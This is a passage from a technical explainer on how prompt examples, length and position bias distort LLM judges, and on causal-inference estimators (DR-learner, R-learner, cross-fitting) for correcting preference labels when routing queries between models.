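Developers often include a few worked examples in a judge's prompt, each with an answer and a verdict. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) varied how many of four such examples ended in acceptance. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, accepted or rejected a model's answers to questions about videos by comparing them with reference answers. Two people labelled 200 answers from each of two question sets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA, and a language model settled their disagreements. The answers were the same in every condition, so only the examples could change the verdicts.

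| Examples that accept the answer | NExT-QA: answers accepted | Wrongly accepted / rejected | MSVD-QA: answers accepted | Wrongly accepted / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 33 / 30 | 64.0% | 31 / 30 |
| 2 of 4, set A | 55.5% | 40 / 42 | 61.5% | 35 / 39 |
| 2 of 4, set B | 55.0% | 33 / 36 | 66.0% | 32 / 27 |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 66 / 7 | 83.0% | 52 / 13 |
| Human labels | 56.5% | – | 63.5% | – |

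Three accepting examples made the judge far too lenient, but three rejecting examples did not make it too strict. On the full NExT-QA test set, the lenient prompt raised the reported accuracy to 82.2%, 26.8 points above the average for the other three prompts. On MSVD-QA, the inflation was 15.6 points. In both tests, the model answering the questions also saw the examples, so the table is better evidence of how the examples affect the judge.

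Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards acceptance, so examples of acceptance reinforced the tendency while examples of rejection only offset it. They did not record the probabilities needed to test this. The evidence for the asymmetry is also limited to one small judge and one skewed set of examples in each direction, and the set with three acceptances had a different mix of question types. However, in a separate test that used one example at a time, scores were 5 to 7 points higher with an acceptance than with a rejection, and one of the acceptances came from a set with the usual mix.

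Much of this leniency would cancel out if a developer compared two models graded with the same prompt, but not if the developer compared one model's score with a published score graded with a different prompt.

### Assertive wording and length in human ratings

People are also prone to such effects. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo instructed language models to answer more or less assertively and asked crowd workers to mark the errors. The crowd workers missed factual errors that expert annotators had found, and missed more when the answer was assertive. The instruction may change more than the tone, and could even add errors, but the experts checked the same answers and would have found those errors too. The models are now old, but the effect depends more on the readers than on the models.

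More recent evidence on length is correlational. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) measured how well the lengths of two answers alone predict which one people prefer. The prediction was right 59% of the time on an Arena dataset and 62% on MT-Bench, another set of chatbot comparisons. On HH-RLHF, a collection of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, it was right 49% of the time, no better than chance.

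A longer answer may contain more useful information, so even voters who judged only by quality might often choose it. These figures therefore do not show that voters are biased towards length. To measure the effect of length itself, researchers would have to show voters the same content at two lengths.

### Removing a bias inside the judge

A developer can try to remove a known bias from the judge. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer computes lists of numbers called activations. Mukherjee and Sitaram looked for a direction in these activations that tracks the length of an answer, then removed only the component along that direction while the judge was running. In a group of 41 judges, the measure of length bias fell from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight preference for shorter answers. But the judges agreed with human labels no more often than before.

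This could happen in at least two ways. A judge that ignores length may still be unable to tell which answer is better. In the warfarin example, it would no longer favor an answer for its extra paragraphs, but it might still overlook the missing dose limit. Length can also be a useful clue. If longer answers are better in some comparisons, ignoring length will remove correct verdicts there as well as wrong ones elsewhere.

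Removing a bias can make a judge less accurate. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark in which the answer that looks better is usually the worse one. The judges were right 48.3% of the time. Averaging their verdicts over both orders of the answers, the standard remedy for position bias, reduced their accuracy to 45.6%. Position bias had partly offset the judges' length bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would be right about half the time on such a benchmark, while one that always picked the longer answer would be right only about 20% of the time.

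The judges' activations contained better information than their verdicts. Mukherjee and Sitaram used human labels to train a small classifier on the activations, and it chose the right answer 84.6% of the time. Much of that accuracy came from surface features, since always choosing the shorter answer would score about 80%. After they removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the classifier was still right 68.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% when trained on shuffled labels. The improvement required human labels, not just a list of biases to remove.

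Xu and colleagues also edited activations. For three unfavourable cues, they found directions that lowered a judge's scores when added. Subtracting them brought the scores back close to what the same judge gave before the cue, though those earlier scores may themselves be wrong. Random directions of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect.

Training produces a similar pattern. Zhou and colleagues trained a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B with extra examples of bad answers that had the biasing features. It lost 9.3% of its correct verdicts on JudgeBiasBench, while a model trained in the usual way lost 31.2%. Its agreement with the reference labels rose by 0.5, 0.9 and 2.8 points on three other benchmarks and fell by 4.0 points on a fourth.

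The trained model may also have overcorrected. It was right on 77.2% of the original pairs but 83.7% of the rewritten ones, where the biasing features nearly always favour the worse answer. A judge that ignored those features should do about equally well on both. The rewriting may have made some pairs easier, but the model may also have learned to mark down features such as citations and confident wording, which would bias it against good answers that have them.

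### From single features to the whole gap

A feature's contribution to the gap on ordinary queries depends both on its effect, which an experiment can estimate, and on how much more often one model uses it than the other. Suppose headings add 0.2 to the expected vote, whatever else the answers contain. If the expensive model uses headings in 90% of its answers and the cheap model in 30%, headings inflate the expensive model's average advantage by 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If both models use them equally often, headings contribute nothing to the average, although they still distort individual comparisons.

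JudgeBiasBench puts the feature that might sway a judge on the worse answer. The resulting error rates help find a judge's weaknesses, but they are a poor estimate of how often it errs on pairs from real use, where the better answer may also be longer or better formatted.

The effects may not add up either, because the effect of each feature can depend on the others. A judge that already favours an answer for its length may be little affected by its headings. No list of features covers every difference between a judge and an expert. Zhou and colleagues deliberately exclude errors that come from a lack of knowledge or poor reasoning, since these are not responses to an irrelevant feature. But Δ includes both kinds of error, so it makes no difference for a router whether a judge preferred the long warfarin answer because of its headings or because it lacked the knowledge that paracetamol needs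 a daily limit.

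## The causal theory: the label gap as a treatment effect

If each query has either a gold-standard label or a preference label, the developer cannot find Δ(q) by subtracting one from the other. Medical researchers have the same problem when each patient receives either a drug or a placebo, and Zhang and colleagues apply the theory statisticians developed for such cases.

### Potential outcomes

Suppose a patient can take either a headache drug or a placebo. The patient has two potential outcomes, which are the pain an hour after taking the drug, Y(1), and the pain an hour after taking the placebo, Y(0). The drug's effect on this patient is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because the patient takes only one of the two. As *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* explains, researchers can still estimate average effects under certain assumptions. For example, if researchers assign the drug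 by coin toss, the two groups are alike on average, so the difference in their average pain estimates the average effect. Jerzy Neyman introduced potential outcomes in 1923 for randomised experiments, and Donald Rubin later extended them to non-experimental data.

An average effect can hide large differences between groups. If the drug lowers pain by 4 points in people with migraine and does nothing for an equal number of people with tension headaches, the average reduction is 2 points, which is not the effect in either group. The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is the average effect among people who share given characteristics x, or E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x]. Here it is −4 for migraine and 0 for tension headaches.

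Zhang and colleagues carry each part of this over to labels:

| | Drug trial | Label gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A patient | A query s, which both models have answered |
| Treatment (t = 1) | The drug | Gold-standard evaluation |
| Control (t = 0) | The placebo | Preference evaluation |
| Outcome | Pain after an hour | The measured quality gain, o |
| Characteristics | Type of headache | The content of the query |

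Every query then has two potential outcomes, the gain that a gold-standard evaluation would record and the gain that a preference evaluation would record:

o(1) = ψ(s) + ε and o(0) = η(s) + ε′.

The dataset contains only o = t·o(1) + (1 − t)·o(0), which is the first if t = 1 and the second if t = 0. Since both errors average zero for each query, they drop out of the expected difference:

E[o(1) − o(0) | s] = ψ(s) − η(s) = Δ(s).

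The shift function is therefore a CATE. Unlike a drug, this treatment does not change its subject. For the warfarin query, the −0.5 is an effect on the recorded gain, while both answers and their quality stay the same.

In practice, the characteristics are a list of numbers that represents the query's text. Zhang and colleagues used 768 numbers per query and compressed them to 50 in their main experiment. If two kinds of query have nearly the same numbers, the developer can estimate only their average shift.

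### Why the shift has to be conditional

A router can send queries to the wrong model even if the developer knows the average shift exactly. For example, a medical service might receive two equally common types of query, dosage questions (like the warfarin query) and wellness questions. The operator uses the expensive model only when its expected gain exceeds w = 0.3.

| | Dosage | Wellness |
|---|---|---|
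| Preference evaluation, η | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Gold-standard evaluation, ψ | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Shift, Δ | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| η corrected by the average shift of −0.275 | 0.325 | −0.075 |
| η corrected by each type's own shift | 0.1 | 0.15 |

Both types should go to the cheap model, because 0.1 and 0.15 are both below the threshold of 0.3. With uncorrected preference labels, the dosage questions go to the expensive model. They still go there after correction by the average shift, because 0.325 is above the threshold. Only correction by the conditional shift brings them below it.

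The average correction also makes the expensive model look worse than the cheap one on wellness questions, where the expensive model is slightly better. This error does no harm with w = 0.3. If the operator lowers w to 0.12, wellness questions should go to the expensive model and dosage questions to the cheap one, but the average correction reverses both assignments.

Subtracting the same amount from every estimate cannot change their order. An operator whose budget covers the expensive model for half of all queries would pick the half with the highest estimated gain, which would be the dosage questions with or without the subtraction. This may be why Zhang and colleagues found that subtracting the mean difference worked about as well as simply pooling the labels.

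### Two datasets as one experiment

In a drug trial, someone assigns the treatment, whereas a developer more often has two datasets that different people collected separately. Lemma 1 in *Meta-Router* shows that the pooled datasets have the same distribution as data from an experiment in which each query arrives and then receives one type of label.

Let f_Q be the density of queries in the gold-standard data, meaning how common each kind of query is there, and f_Q′ the density in the preference data. Let κ be the share of gold-standard labels in the pool. The lemma compares two ways of generating a record:

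| Step | Two pooled datasets | One experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose the gold-standard dataset with probability κ, otherwise the preference dataset | Draw a query s from the mixture κf_Q + (1 − κ)f_Q′ |
| 2 | Draw a query from the chosen dataset's own distribution | Assign a gold-standard label with probability p(s), otherwise a preference label |
| 3 | Record the label | Record o(1) or o(0) |

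The probability in the second step is the propensity score:

p(s) = κf_Q(s) / (κf_Q(s) + (1 − κ)f_Q′(s)).

The proof starts with the two datasets, where the density of gold-standard records with query s is κf_Q(s). In the experiment, it is the mixture density at s multiplied by p(s). The mixture density is also the denominator of p(s), so it cancels and leaves κf_Q(s) again. The same calculation gives (1 − κ)f_Q′(s) for preference records. The third step is the same in both columns, so no one could tell from the pooled data which procedure produced it.

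With 100 gold-standard labels and 4,400 votes, κ is about 2.2%. If both datasets are random samples of the same traffic, the densities are equal and the propensity score p(s) is 2.2% for every query. Experts may instead concentrate on risky questions. If 80 of the 100 gold-standard labels are on dosage questions and 20 on wellness questions, while the votes divide evenly, the propensity score is 80 / 2,280, or 3.5%, for dosage questions and 20 / 2,220, or 0.9%, for wellness questions. This imbalance does not bias the shift for either type, because the developer still compares questions of the same type.

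The lemma is an application of Bayes' rule and cannot show that the comparison is fair. The experiment in the right-hand column assumes that every query, including the 4,400 that no expert has seen, has an o(1) with expectation ψ(s). Generalizing from the 100 labelled queries to the others requires three further assumptions.

### Consistency: one meaning for each kind of label

Consistency means that the recorded gain equals the potential outcome for the label the query received. This requires each kind of label to have a single meaning. In medicine, according to *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes*, the choice of clinician or equipment should not affect the outcome once the treatment is settled. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* explains that versions of a treatment can still differ as long as the differences do not meaningfully change its effect,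 so two physicians who apply a rubric in the same way cause no problem.

Preference labels from different sources can easily break this assumption. The router survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) reports that RouteLLM improved substantially when its developers added labels from an LLM judge to the votes from Chatbot Arena. In Zhang and colleagues' notation, labels from both sources would have t = 0.

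Suppose η for dosage questions is 0.6 among voters and 0.9 for the judge, and the data contain equal numbers of labels from each. The average preference label is 0.75, so the estimated shift is 0.1 − 0.75 = −0.65. The corrected labels average 0.1 across the dataset, as they should. But if the developer later adds a batch from the judge alone, the same correction changes the batch's average from 0.9 to 0.25. For a batch from voters alone, the corrected average is −0.05. To avoid this, the developer can record the source of every label and estimate a separate shift for each source. A new judge prompt may also count as a new source, since Ahmad and colleagues found that the examples in a prompt can make a judge more lenient.

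A query's label must also not depend on which labels other queries receive. An expert who grows stricter after grading fifty long answers in a row would violate this condition.

### No unmeasured confounding: why a query received its label

Among queries with the same characteristics, which type of label a query receives must be unrelated to what either label would be. Statisticians call this assumption no unmeasured confounding. It allows experts to see more hard queries than voters do, provided the difficulty is visible in the query text. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) classifies such selection as "missing at random", a type of missing data that standard methods can handle. Those methods fail when the reason for the selection is not in the text.

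Suppose both models can read the patient's medical record but the router sees only the query. One in five dosage questions comes from a patient with several other prescriptions. On these questions, the expensive model's gain under the rubric is 0.5, and on the rest it is 0, so ψ is still 0.1 on average. Voters miss the difference and give 0.6 in both cases. Staff can see the records and send physicians mainly the complicated cases, so these make up 80% of the dosage questions with gold-standard labels.

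The average gold-standard label is now 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The estimated shift is −0.2 instead of −0.5, so the corrected votes average 0.4. The router then sends every dosage question to the expensive model. Collecting more gold-standard labels in the same way would not help.

A developer can create a similar problem by sending questions with split votes to experts, even though a split vote was a useful sign in the study of TikTok comments that a comment needed an expert. If the developer sends every dosage question with a tied vote to an expert and removes it from the preference data, the remaining votes average (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.75 instead of 0.6. The type of label now depends on the vote, which is itself one of the two potential outcomes. The developer could instead keep all the votes and also send experts a random share of the questions without ties. The chance of expert review would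 then be known for every question, so the developer could weight the labels to account for it.

To target expert time more safely, Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing queries for which the current router is uncertain or close to its threshold. This choice depends only on the query, so it does not introduce hidden selection, but the other queries still need some chance of being chosen.

Using different model versions for the votes and the expert grades can also distort the estimate. Suppose voters compared the expensive model with an old version of the cheap one, while experts graded the current version. On wellness questions, voters gave the expensive model an advantage of 0.5 over the old version but would give it only 0.2 over the current one. Experts gave it 0.15 over the current one. The estimated shift is 0.15 − 0.5 = −0.35, but only 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05 comes from the method of evaluation.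 The correction brings the old votes to the experts' 0.15, but it would turn new votes on the current version into −0.15, wrongly favoring the cheap model.

Adding the model version to the query's characteristics would not help here, because the old version has only votes and the current version has only gold-standard labels. It would help if both kinds of label covered both versions. Zhang and colleagues propose the same approach for routers that choose among more than two models, adding the pair of models to the characteristics so that each pair has its own shift.

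According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, researchers usually cannot fully test such assumptions with statistics and have to justify them from what they know about the process. Developers are in a better position than many medical researchers because they can choose at random which queries go to an expert, so no hidden feature of a query can influence the choice. Zhang and colleagues recommend drawing both datasets from the same traffic. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also requires random sampling for human labelling when human labels are used to correct a judge's average score.

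### Overlap: queries that only one kind of label covers

Overlap requires p(s) to stay between some small positive number and one minus that number, so that every kind of query can receive either label. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* notes that this is the only one of the three assumptions that can be checked directly against the data.

A likely cause of failure is having gold-standard labels only where answers are easy to check. If every gold-standard label in the medical service is on a unit conversion, like the question about half a milligram, the votes agree with the labels and the estimated shift is zero. A regression will still return an estimate for the warfarin query, but that estimate may well be close to zero too. The votes would then stay at 0.6, and nothing in the training data would contradict the estimate.

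A developer can look for such gaps by estimating the ratio of the two query densities and finding where it becomes extreme. Zhang and colleagues outline, as future work, a version of their method that would keep all the gold-standard labels but use preference labels only where the datasets overlap. It can keep all the gold-standard labels because a query type with gold-standard labels and no votes needs no correction. The harmful case is a query type with votes but no gold-standard labels. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that without any gold-standard labels in a domain, no current method can align a router with that domain's gold standard.

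Thin overlap also makes the estimated shift imprecise. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 gold-standard labels were on wellness questions. If those labels have a standard deviation of 0.4, the estimated shift has a standard error of about 0.09, which is larger than the size of the true shift (−0.05).

### Δ depends on how the scales are matched

Because rubrics and votes use different scales, the developer multiplies the gold-standard gains by a constant c, and the shift becomes cψ(s) − η(s). Zhang and colleagues list three ways to choose c: matching the largest absolute values, matching the variances, or making the two distributions as similar as possible. These methods can give different values of c. For example, if the largest rubric gain is 0.5 and the largest vote is 1, with standard deviations of 0.175 and 0.7, the first method gives c = 2 and the second gives c = 4.

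| c | Dosage: cψ | Dosage: Δ | Wellness: cψ | Wellness: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Voters slightly overrate the expensive model on wellness questions when c = 1 and underrate it when c = 2. Neither description is more correct, because a vote records which answer won but not by how much.

For the same reason, a nonzero Δ does not prove that voters made mistakes. If one answer was better by 0.1 and every voter noticed and chose it, η would be 1 and, with c = 1, the shift would be −0.9. If the answer was better by 0.5 and every voter chose it, η would still be 1. A single multiplier cannot match both cases, so part of Δ comes from recording a difference in quality as only a win or a loss.

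The choice of c does not change which model should answer, as long as the operator also multiplies the threshold w by c. With c = 4, the threshold for the dosage gain of 0.4 rises from 0.3 to 1.2. But c does affect how well the developer can estimate the shift from limited data. When Zhang and colleagues skipped the rescaling, their routers were not significantly better than one trained on gold-standard labels alone. This is probably because Δ is close to −η when gold-standard gains are very small. The correction must then cancel almost everything in the votes, and their noise obscures the small gain that remains.

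Rescaling also cannot fix errors that differ between the systems being compared. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) examines this problem for developers who use an LLM judge to decide whether to release a change. If the judge is equally accurate on outputs from the old and new systems, its errors shrink every measured improvement by the same factor, and the developer can correct for this by dividing by that factor. In the paper's example, 65% of the new system's outputs are good, 2 percentage points more than the old system's. But the judge recognises good outputs from the new system 3 percentage points less often than good outputs from the old one, so the measured change is a loss of 0.25 points. The figures imply that equal errors would have reduced the measured improvement to 1.7 points, and that the difference in accuracy subtracts another 0.03 × 65 = 1.95 points.

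### When a query can have both labels

Δ is ψ − η with or without the causal vocabulary, which adds no information to the data. A developer could fit one regression to each dataset and subtract the results. The causal theory gives the conditions under which this subtraction is valid. It also lets the developer use existing methods for estimating a CATE, including the R-learner and the DR-learner, which Zhang and colleagues use.

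However, the analogy with medicine is weaker for LLM judges than for crowds. A patient cannot take the drug and the placebo at the same time, but a developer who sends a query to an expert can also run the judge on it at almost no extra cost. The developer then has both potential outcomes and can estimate Δ by fitting a regression to the paired differences r − y.

Much work on correcting judges starts from such pairs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) assumes a small set of responses with both an expert label and a judge label, and a much larger set with only a judge label. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses the same layout and assigns items to the two sets at random. In this layout, only the gold-standard labels on the larger set are missing, since every response has a judge label. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026)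 shows how to calculate the number of human labels a developer needs for a given precision.

Pairing also removes variation that the two labels share. Suppose that across 100 dosage questions, the gold-standard gains have a standard deviation of 0.4, and so do the judge's gains after averaging over repeated runs. If their correlation is 0.8, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the average shift has a standard error of 0.025. If the judge had labelled a very large number of other dosage questions instead, the standard error would be 0.04. Below a correlation of 0.5, pairing gives the larger standard error, because the differences vary more than the gold-standard gains do.

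Paired labels can even protect against hidden selection, but only if the judge's bias is the same in the hidden groups. In the example where staff forwarded complicated cases, suppose the voters are replaced by a judge that gives the expensive model 1.0 on complicated cases and 0.5 on the rest. The judge's average is still 0.6, and it overrates the expensive model by 0.5 in both groups, so the paired differences are −0.5 whichever cases the physicians see. With unpaired labels, the developer would compare the physicians' 0.4 with the judge's 0.6 and get −0.2. If the judge instead gave 0.6 to both groups, as the voters did, the paired labels would also give −0.2.

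In their medical experiment, Zhang and colleagues also collected both labels for all 5,000 queries, and the gold-standard gain was on average about 0.47 lower than the preference gain. They then hid one of the two labels on each training query, and none of the routers they compared was trained on paired differences. Their results therefore show how the method performs when labels are unpaired, but not whether a developer with an LLM judge would do better with a simple regression on paired labels.

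The missing-outcome problem is harder to avoid for crowd votes. A developer could pay people to vote on the gold-standard items, but these people may have a different η from Arena's visitors because they did not ask the questions. If an archive of votes does not include the answers, experts cannot grade them.

### When the treatment is the model that answered

Most other causal work on language models addresses a different question. Frauen and colleagues, for example, describe routing as a causal problem in which the query is the confounder, the model that answered is the treatment, and the resulting quality or utility is the outcome. The missing outcome is the quality or utility another model would have achieved on the same query.

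This matters when developers learn from the logs of a system that already routes queries. Say half the queries are easy and half are hard. The large model is right on 95% of easy queries and 70% of hard ones, and the small model on 90% and 40%. The existing router sends 90% of the hard queries and 10% of the easy ones to the large model. In the log, the large model is right 72.5% of the time and the small one 85%, but if each model answered every query, the large one would be right 82.5% of the time and the small one 65%.

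Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, train routers on logs with one outcome per query. Their outcome is a utility y, the quality of the answer minus its cost multiplied by a weight λ. They assume that one query's outcome does not depend on which models other queries received, that nothing beyond the query's recorded characteristics x influences both the choice of model and the outcome, and that every model has some chance of receiving every query. To estimate the utility of model t on a query, they use

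Ŷ(t) = r̂(t) + 1[t answered] × (y − r̂(t)) / p̂(t).

Here r̂(t) is the model's predicted utility given x, and p̂(t) is the estimated probability that the old router would choose that model for such a query. The indicator 1[t answered] is 1 for the model that answered and 0 for the others. If the model that answered had a predicted utility of 0.7, an actual utility of 1 and a 50% chance of being chosen, its estimate is 0.7 + 0.3 / 0.5 = 1.3. Dividing by the probability makes each logged answer also count for similar queries that went to other models. Individual estimates can be far from the truth, but they are right on average if either r̂ or p̂ is correct, which is called double robustness.

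To test this, Tsiourvas and colleagues simulated logs from two benchmarks that contain every model's answer to every query. On SPROUT, one of the two, with cost not considered, a router trained without correcting for selection reached 66.9% accuracy. A router with a separate outcome regression for each model reached 83.3%, and their best method reached 85.0%. A router trained on all the answers reached 86.0%.

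Tsiourvas and colleagues attribute the first router's poor result to selection bias, but their simulation makes this uncertain. They chose the logged model with a probability that rose with its actual accuracy on that query. When answers are scored as right or wrong, a right answer was up to 2.7 times as likely to enter the log as a wrong one. Selection therefore depended on the outcome, which their second assumption rules out unless x fully determines that outcome. Selection also raised every model's apparent odds of success by a similar factor, so it should have had little effect on which model looked best on a given query. Some of the 16-point gap between the first two routers may come from other differences in how they were built.

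The two causal problems can occur in the same data. In *Meta-Router*, both models have answered every query, but the evaluation is uncertain. Tsiourvas and colleagues take the evaluation as given and estimate what the other models would have scored. If the scores in a log came from an LLM judge that overrated the expensive model by 0.5 on dosage questions, that model's estimated advantage would still be 0.6 instead of the true 0.1, even after a perfect correction for the old router's choices.

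## Estimating the shift from few gold labels

A developer who does not know Δ can estimate it from the gold-standard and preference data and then use the estimate as if it were the true shift. Zhang and colleagues do this in two steps:

1. Estimate the shift function from both datasets. Call the estimate Δ̂(q).
2. Add Δ̂(q) to each preference label y to make a pseudo-gold label, then fit one regression to the gold-standard and pseudo-gold labels together.

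With n gold-standard labels r and m preference labels y, the regression looks for the function h that minimises

(1 / (n + m)) × [ Σ (r − h(q))² + Σ (y + Δ̂(q) − h(q))² ] + Λ(h).

The first sum runs over the gold-standard labels and the second over the preference labels. Λ(h) optionally penalizes complicated functions to limit overfitting. The resulting h is the router's estimate of ψ.

On the warfarin query, a correct Δ̂ of −0.5 turns a vote for the long answer into 0.5, a tie into −0.5 and a vote for the short answer into −1.5. With vote shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, the average of these values is 0.1, which equals ψ.

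The second step cannot fix an error in Δ̂ from the first step, because the objective gives a pseudo-gold label the same weight as a gold-standard label, however uncertain the correction. With 100 gold-standard labels and 4,400 votes on the same kinds of query, a Δ̂ that is 0.1 too high makes the estimate of ψ about 0.098 too high.

### Subtracting two regressions

The simplest approach is to estimate ψ with a regression μ̂1 fitted to the gold-standard labels and η with a regression μ̂0 fitted to the preference labels, then subtract μ̂0 from μ̂1.

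This does almost nothing for a router. The pseudo-gold labels for a query average η + μ̂1 − μ̂0. With thousands of votes, μ̂0 should be fairly close to η, so the two nearly cancel and leave μ̂1, the prediction of a regression on the gold-standard labels alone. Suppose the few gold-standard labels on dosage questions happen to average 0.25 instead of 0.1. The estimated shift is then 0.25 − 0.6 = −0.35, and the corrected votes also average 0.25.

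Subtraction can also create variation in Δ̂ that does not exist in Δ. Nie and Wager (2017) explain in *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* that penalising the complexity of each regression separately can push their difference away from zero even where the true effect is zero, especially when the groups differ in size. With 100 gold-standard labels, μ̂1 may be nearly flat while μ̂0 follows real differences in the votes between topics. Δ̂ then varies between topics in the opposite direction, even if the true shift is constant.

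Kennedy (2023), in *Towards optimal doubly robust estimation of heterogeneous causal effects*, simulates 1,000 units whose expected outcome follows the same irregular curve with and without treatment, so the true effect is zero everywhere. But 10% of units are treated in one half of the range and 90% in the other. The regression for treated units tends to be too smooth where few units are treated, while the regression for untreated units tends to be too irregular where few are untreated. The estimated effect, which is their difference, is therefore an irregular curve instead of a flat line.

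*Hybrid Meta-Learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Liang, van der Laan and Alaa, 2026) calls such methods indirect because they regularise the two outcome models instead of the effect itself. Direct methods, such as the DR-learner and the R-learner that Zhang and colleagues use, let the developer keep Δ̂ simple without also simplifying the predictions of votes and grades.

### The DR-learner

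The DR-learner starts from μ̂1 − μ̂0 and corrects it using the errors that the two regressions make on actual labels. Each record in the pooled data has a query s, a label type t (1 for gold-standard, 0 for preference) and a measured gain o. For each record, Kennedy computes a pseudo-outcome:

φ = (t − p̂) / (p̂(1 − p̂)) × (o − μ̂_t) + μ̂1 − μ̂0.

Here p̂ is the query's estimated propensity score, and μ̂_t is the prediction for the record's label type. The developer then regresses φ on the queries' characteristics to get Δ̂.

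The propensity score p and the outcome regressions μ1 and μ0 are nuisance functions, which the developer must estimate only to reach Δ. The outcome regressions provide a first guess, and the residual o − μ̂_t measures their error on each record. The estimator multiplies that residual by 1/p̂ for a gold-standard label, because each such label represents many similar queries that no expert graded, and by −1/(1 − p̂) for a preference label.

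Suppose 2% of dosage questions have a gold-standard label. The gold-standard regression correctly predicts an average label of 0.1, but the preference regression predicts 0.5 when the true average preference label is 0.6. Subtracting the preference prediction from the gold-standard prediction would give a shift of −0.4 instead of −0.5.

| Label | Residual | Multiplier | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-standard, o = 0.2 | 0.1 | 50 | 5 − 0.4 = 4.6 |
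| Preference, o = 1 | 0.5 | −1.02 | −0.51 − 0.4 ≈ −0.91 |

φ only has to be right on average, so a single value can be 4.6 even though a shift that large is impossible when both gains lie between −1 and 1. The gold-standard residuals average zero and the preference residuals average 0.1, so φ averages about −0.4 − 0.1 = −0.5, which removes the error in the preference regression.

However, φ multiplies the noise in each gold-standard label by 50. If the gold-standard labels have a standard deviation of 0.4, φ has a standard deviation of 20 on the records with those labels. These records are 2% of the total but produce about 95% of the variance in φ. This noise isn't a problem if the developer wants only the average shift, because the average of φ over 4,500 records has a standard error of about 0.04, which is no larger than the standard error from subtracting the two average labels.

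The estimates become unreliable when the developer wants a different shift for each kind of query. Suppose the final regression averages φ over groups of 20 similar questions, and one group has 19 typical votes and one gold-standard label of 0.2. The estimated shift for that group is −0.25. If the label had been −0.2 instead, its φ would have been −15.4 and the group's estimate −1.25. Two-thirds of groups of this size would have no gold-standard label, so nothing in them could correct an error in μ̂1.

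### The R-learner

The R-learner avoids dividing by the propensity score. It needs p and one other nuisance function, γ(s), the expected label for a query when the developer ignores the label's type. This is the quantity that simple pooling estimates, γ = η + pΔ. Subtracting it from a gold-standard label leaves (1 − p)Δ plus noise, and subtracting it from a preference label leaves −pΔ plus noise. One equation covers both:

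o − γ(s) = (t − p(s)) × Δ(s) + noise.

The economist Peter Robinson used this equation in 1988, and the R in R-learner refers partly to him. Nie and Wager turn it into a way to estimate Δ, by looking for the function h that minimises the average of

[(o − γ̂(s)) − (t − p̂(s)) × h(s)]²

plus a penalty on complexity. They call this squared error the R-loss.

For the dosage questions, γ is 0.6 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.59. A gold-standard label of 0.2 has a residual of −0.39 and a coefficient of 0.98. Dividing the residual by the coefficient gives an implied shift of about −0.40. A vote of 1 has a residual of 0.41 and a coefficient of −0.02, so its implied shift is −20.5. The squared error weights each implied shift by the square of its coefficient, which is 0.96 for the gold-standard label and 0.0004 for the vote, so the extreme value has almost no influence. The DR-learner, by contrast, gives its extreme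 values the same weight as the others.

The weights matter in practice. Nie and Wager also tested the U-learner, which uses the same implied shifts without the weights. Its instability led to large errors, even with a lower limit of 0.05 on the propensity estimates.

When gold-standard labels are this scarce, p is close to 0 and γ is close to η, so using the R-learner effectively means training a model to predict votes, subtracting its prediction from each of the 100 gold-standard labels, and fitting Δ̂ to the 100 differences. Extra votes improve the estimate of η, but the developer still has only 100 points from which to learn how the shift varies.

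The two methods can also give different answers when the model of Δ is too simple. In the earlier dataset, 80 gold-standard labels are on dosage questions, where the shift is −0.5, and 20 are on wellness questions, where it is −0.05. If the developer fits a single shift for both types, the DR-learner estimates the average over all queries, which is −0.28. The R-learner instead estimates −0.41, because it gives more weight to the type with more gold-standard labels.

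That weighting helps if the shift is constant. Noise in the gold-standard labels would then give the R-learner a standard error of 0.040, compared with 0.050 for the DR-learner. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) recommends the residual method for a constant effect, because the DR-learner's pseudo-outcomes can be very large even when the nuisance functions are exactly right.

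### Why the developer splits the data

A flexible regression can nearly reproduce the labels it was trained on, especially if there are only 100. Its residuals on those labels are then close to zero, even if it predicts other queries badly. This would nearly eliminate the DR-learner's correction for gold-standard labels, and the error in μ̂1 would pass into Δ̂, as it does with subtraction.

To prevent this, the developer can divide the records into, say, five parts. For each part, they train the nuisance models on the other four and use those models to predict only the held-out part. Statisticians call this cross-fitting. Every record still contributes to the final regression, but no nuisance model is trained on a label it predicts. Nie and Wager typically use five or ten parts. Kennedy splits the data in half, swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. Splitting also lets Kennedy prove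 results without specifying which method the developer uses to estimate the nuisance functions.

The loss of training data from sample splitting is noticeable with 100 gold-standard labels, because each μ̂1 trains on 80 labels with five parts and only 50 with two. Zhang and colleagues omit sample splitting from their description for simplicity and say that developers can easily add it.

### What the guarantees promise

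The DR-learner is doubly robust, which means that it can approach the true shift as the data grow if either the propensity model or the outcome regressions are right. Kennedy's formula for the average error of φ at a given query shows why:

(p̂ − p)(μ̂1 − μ1) / p̂ + (p̂ − p)(μ̂0 − μ0) / (1 − p̂).
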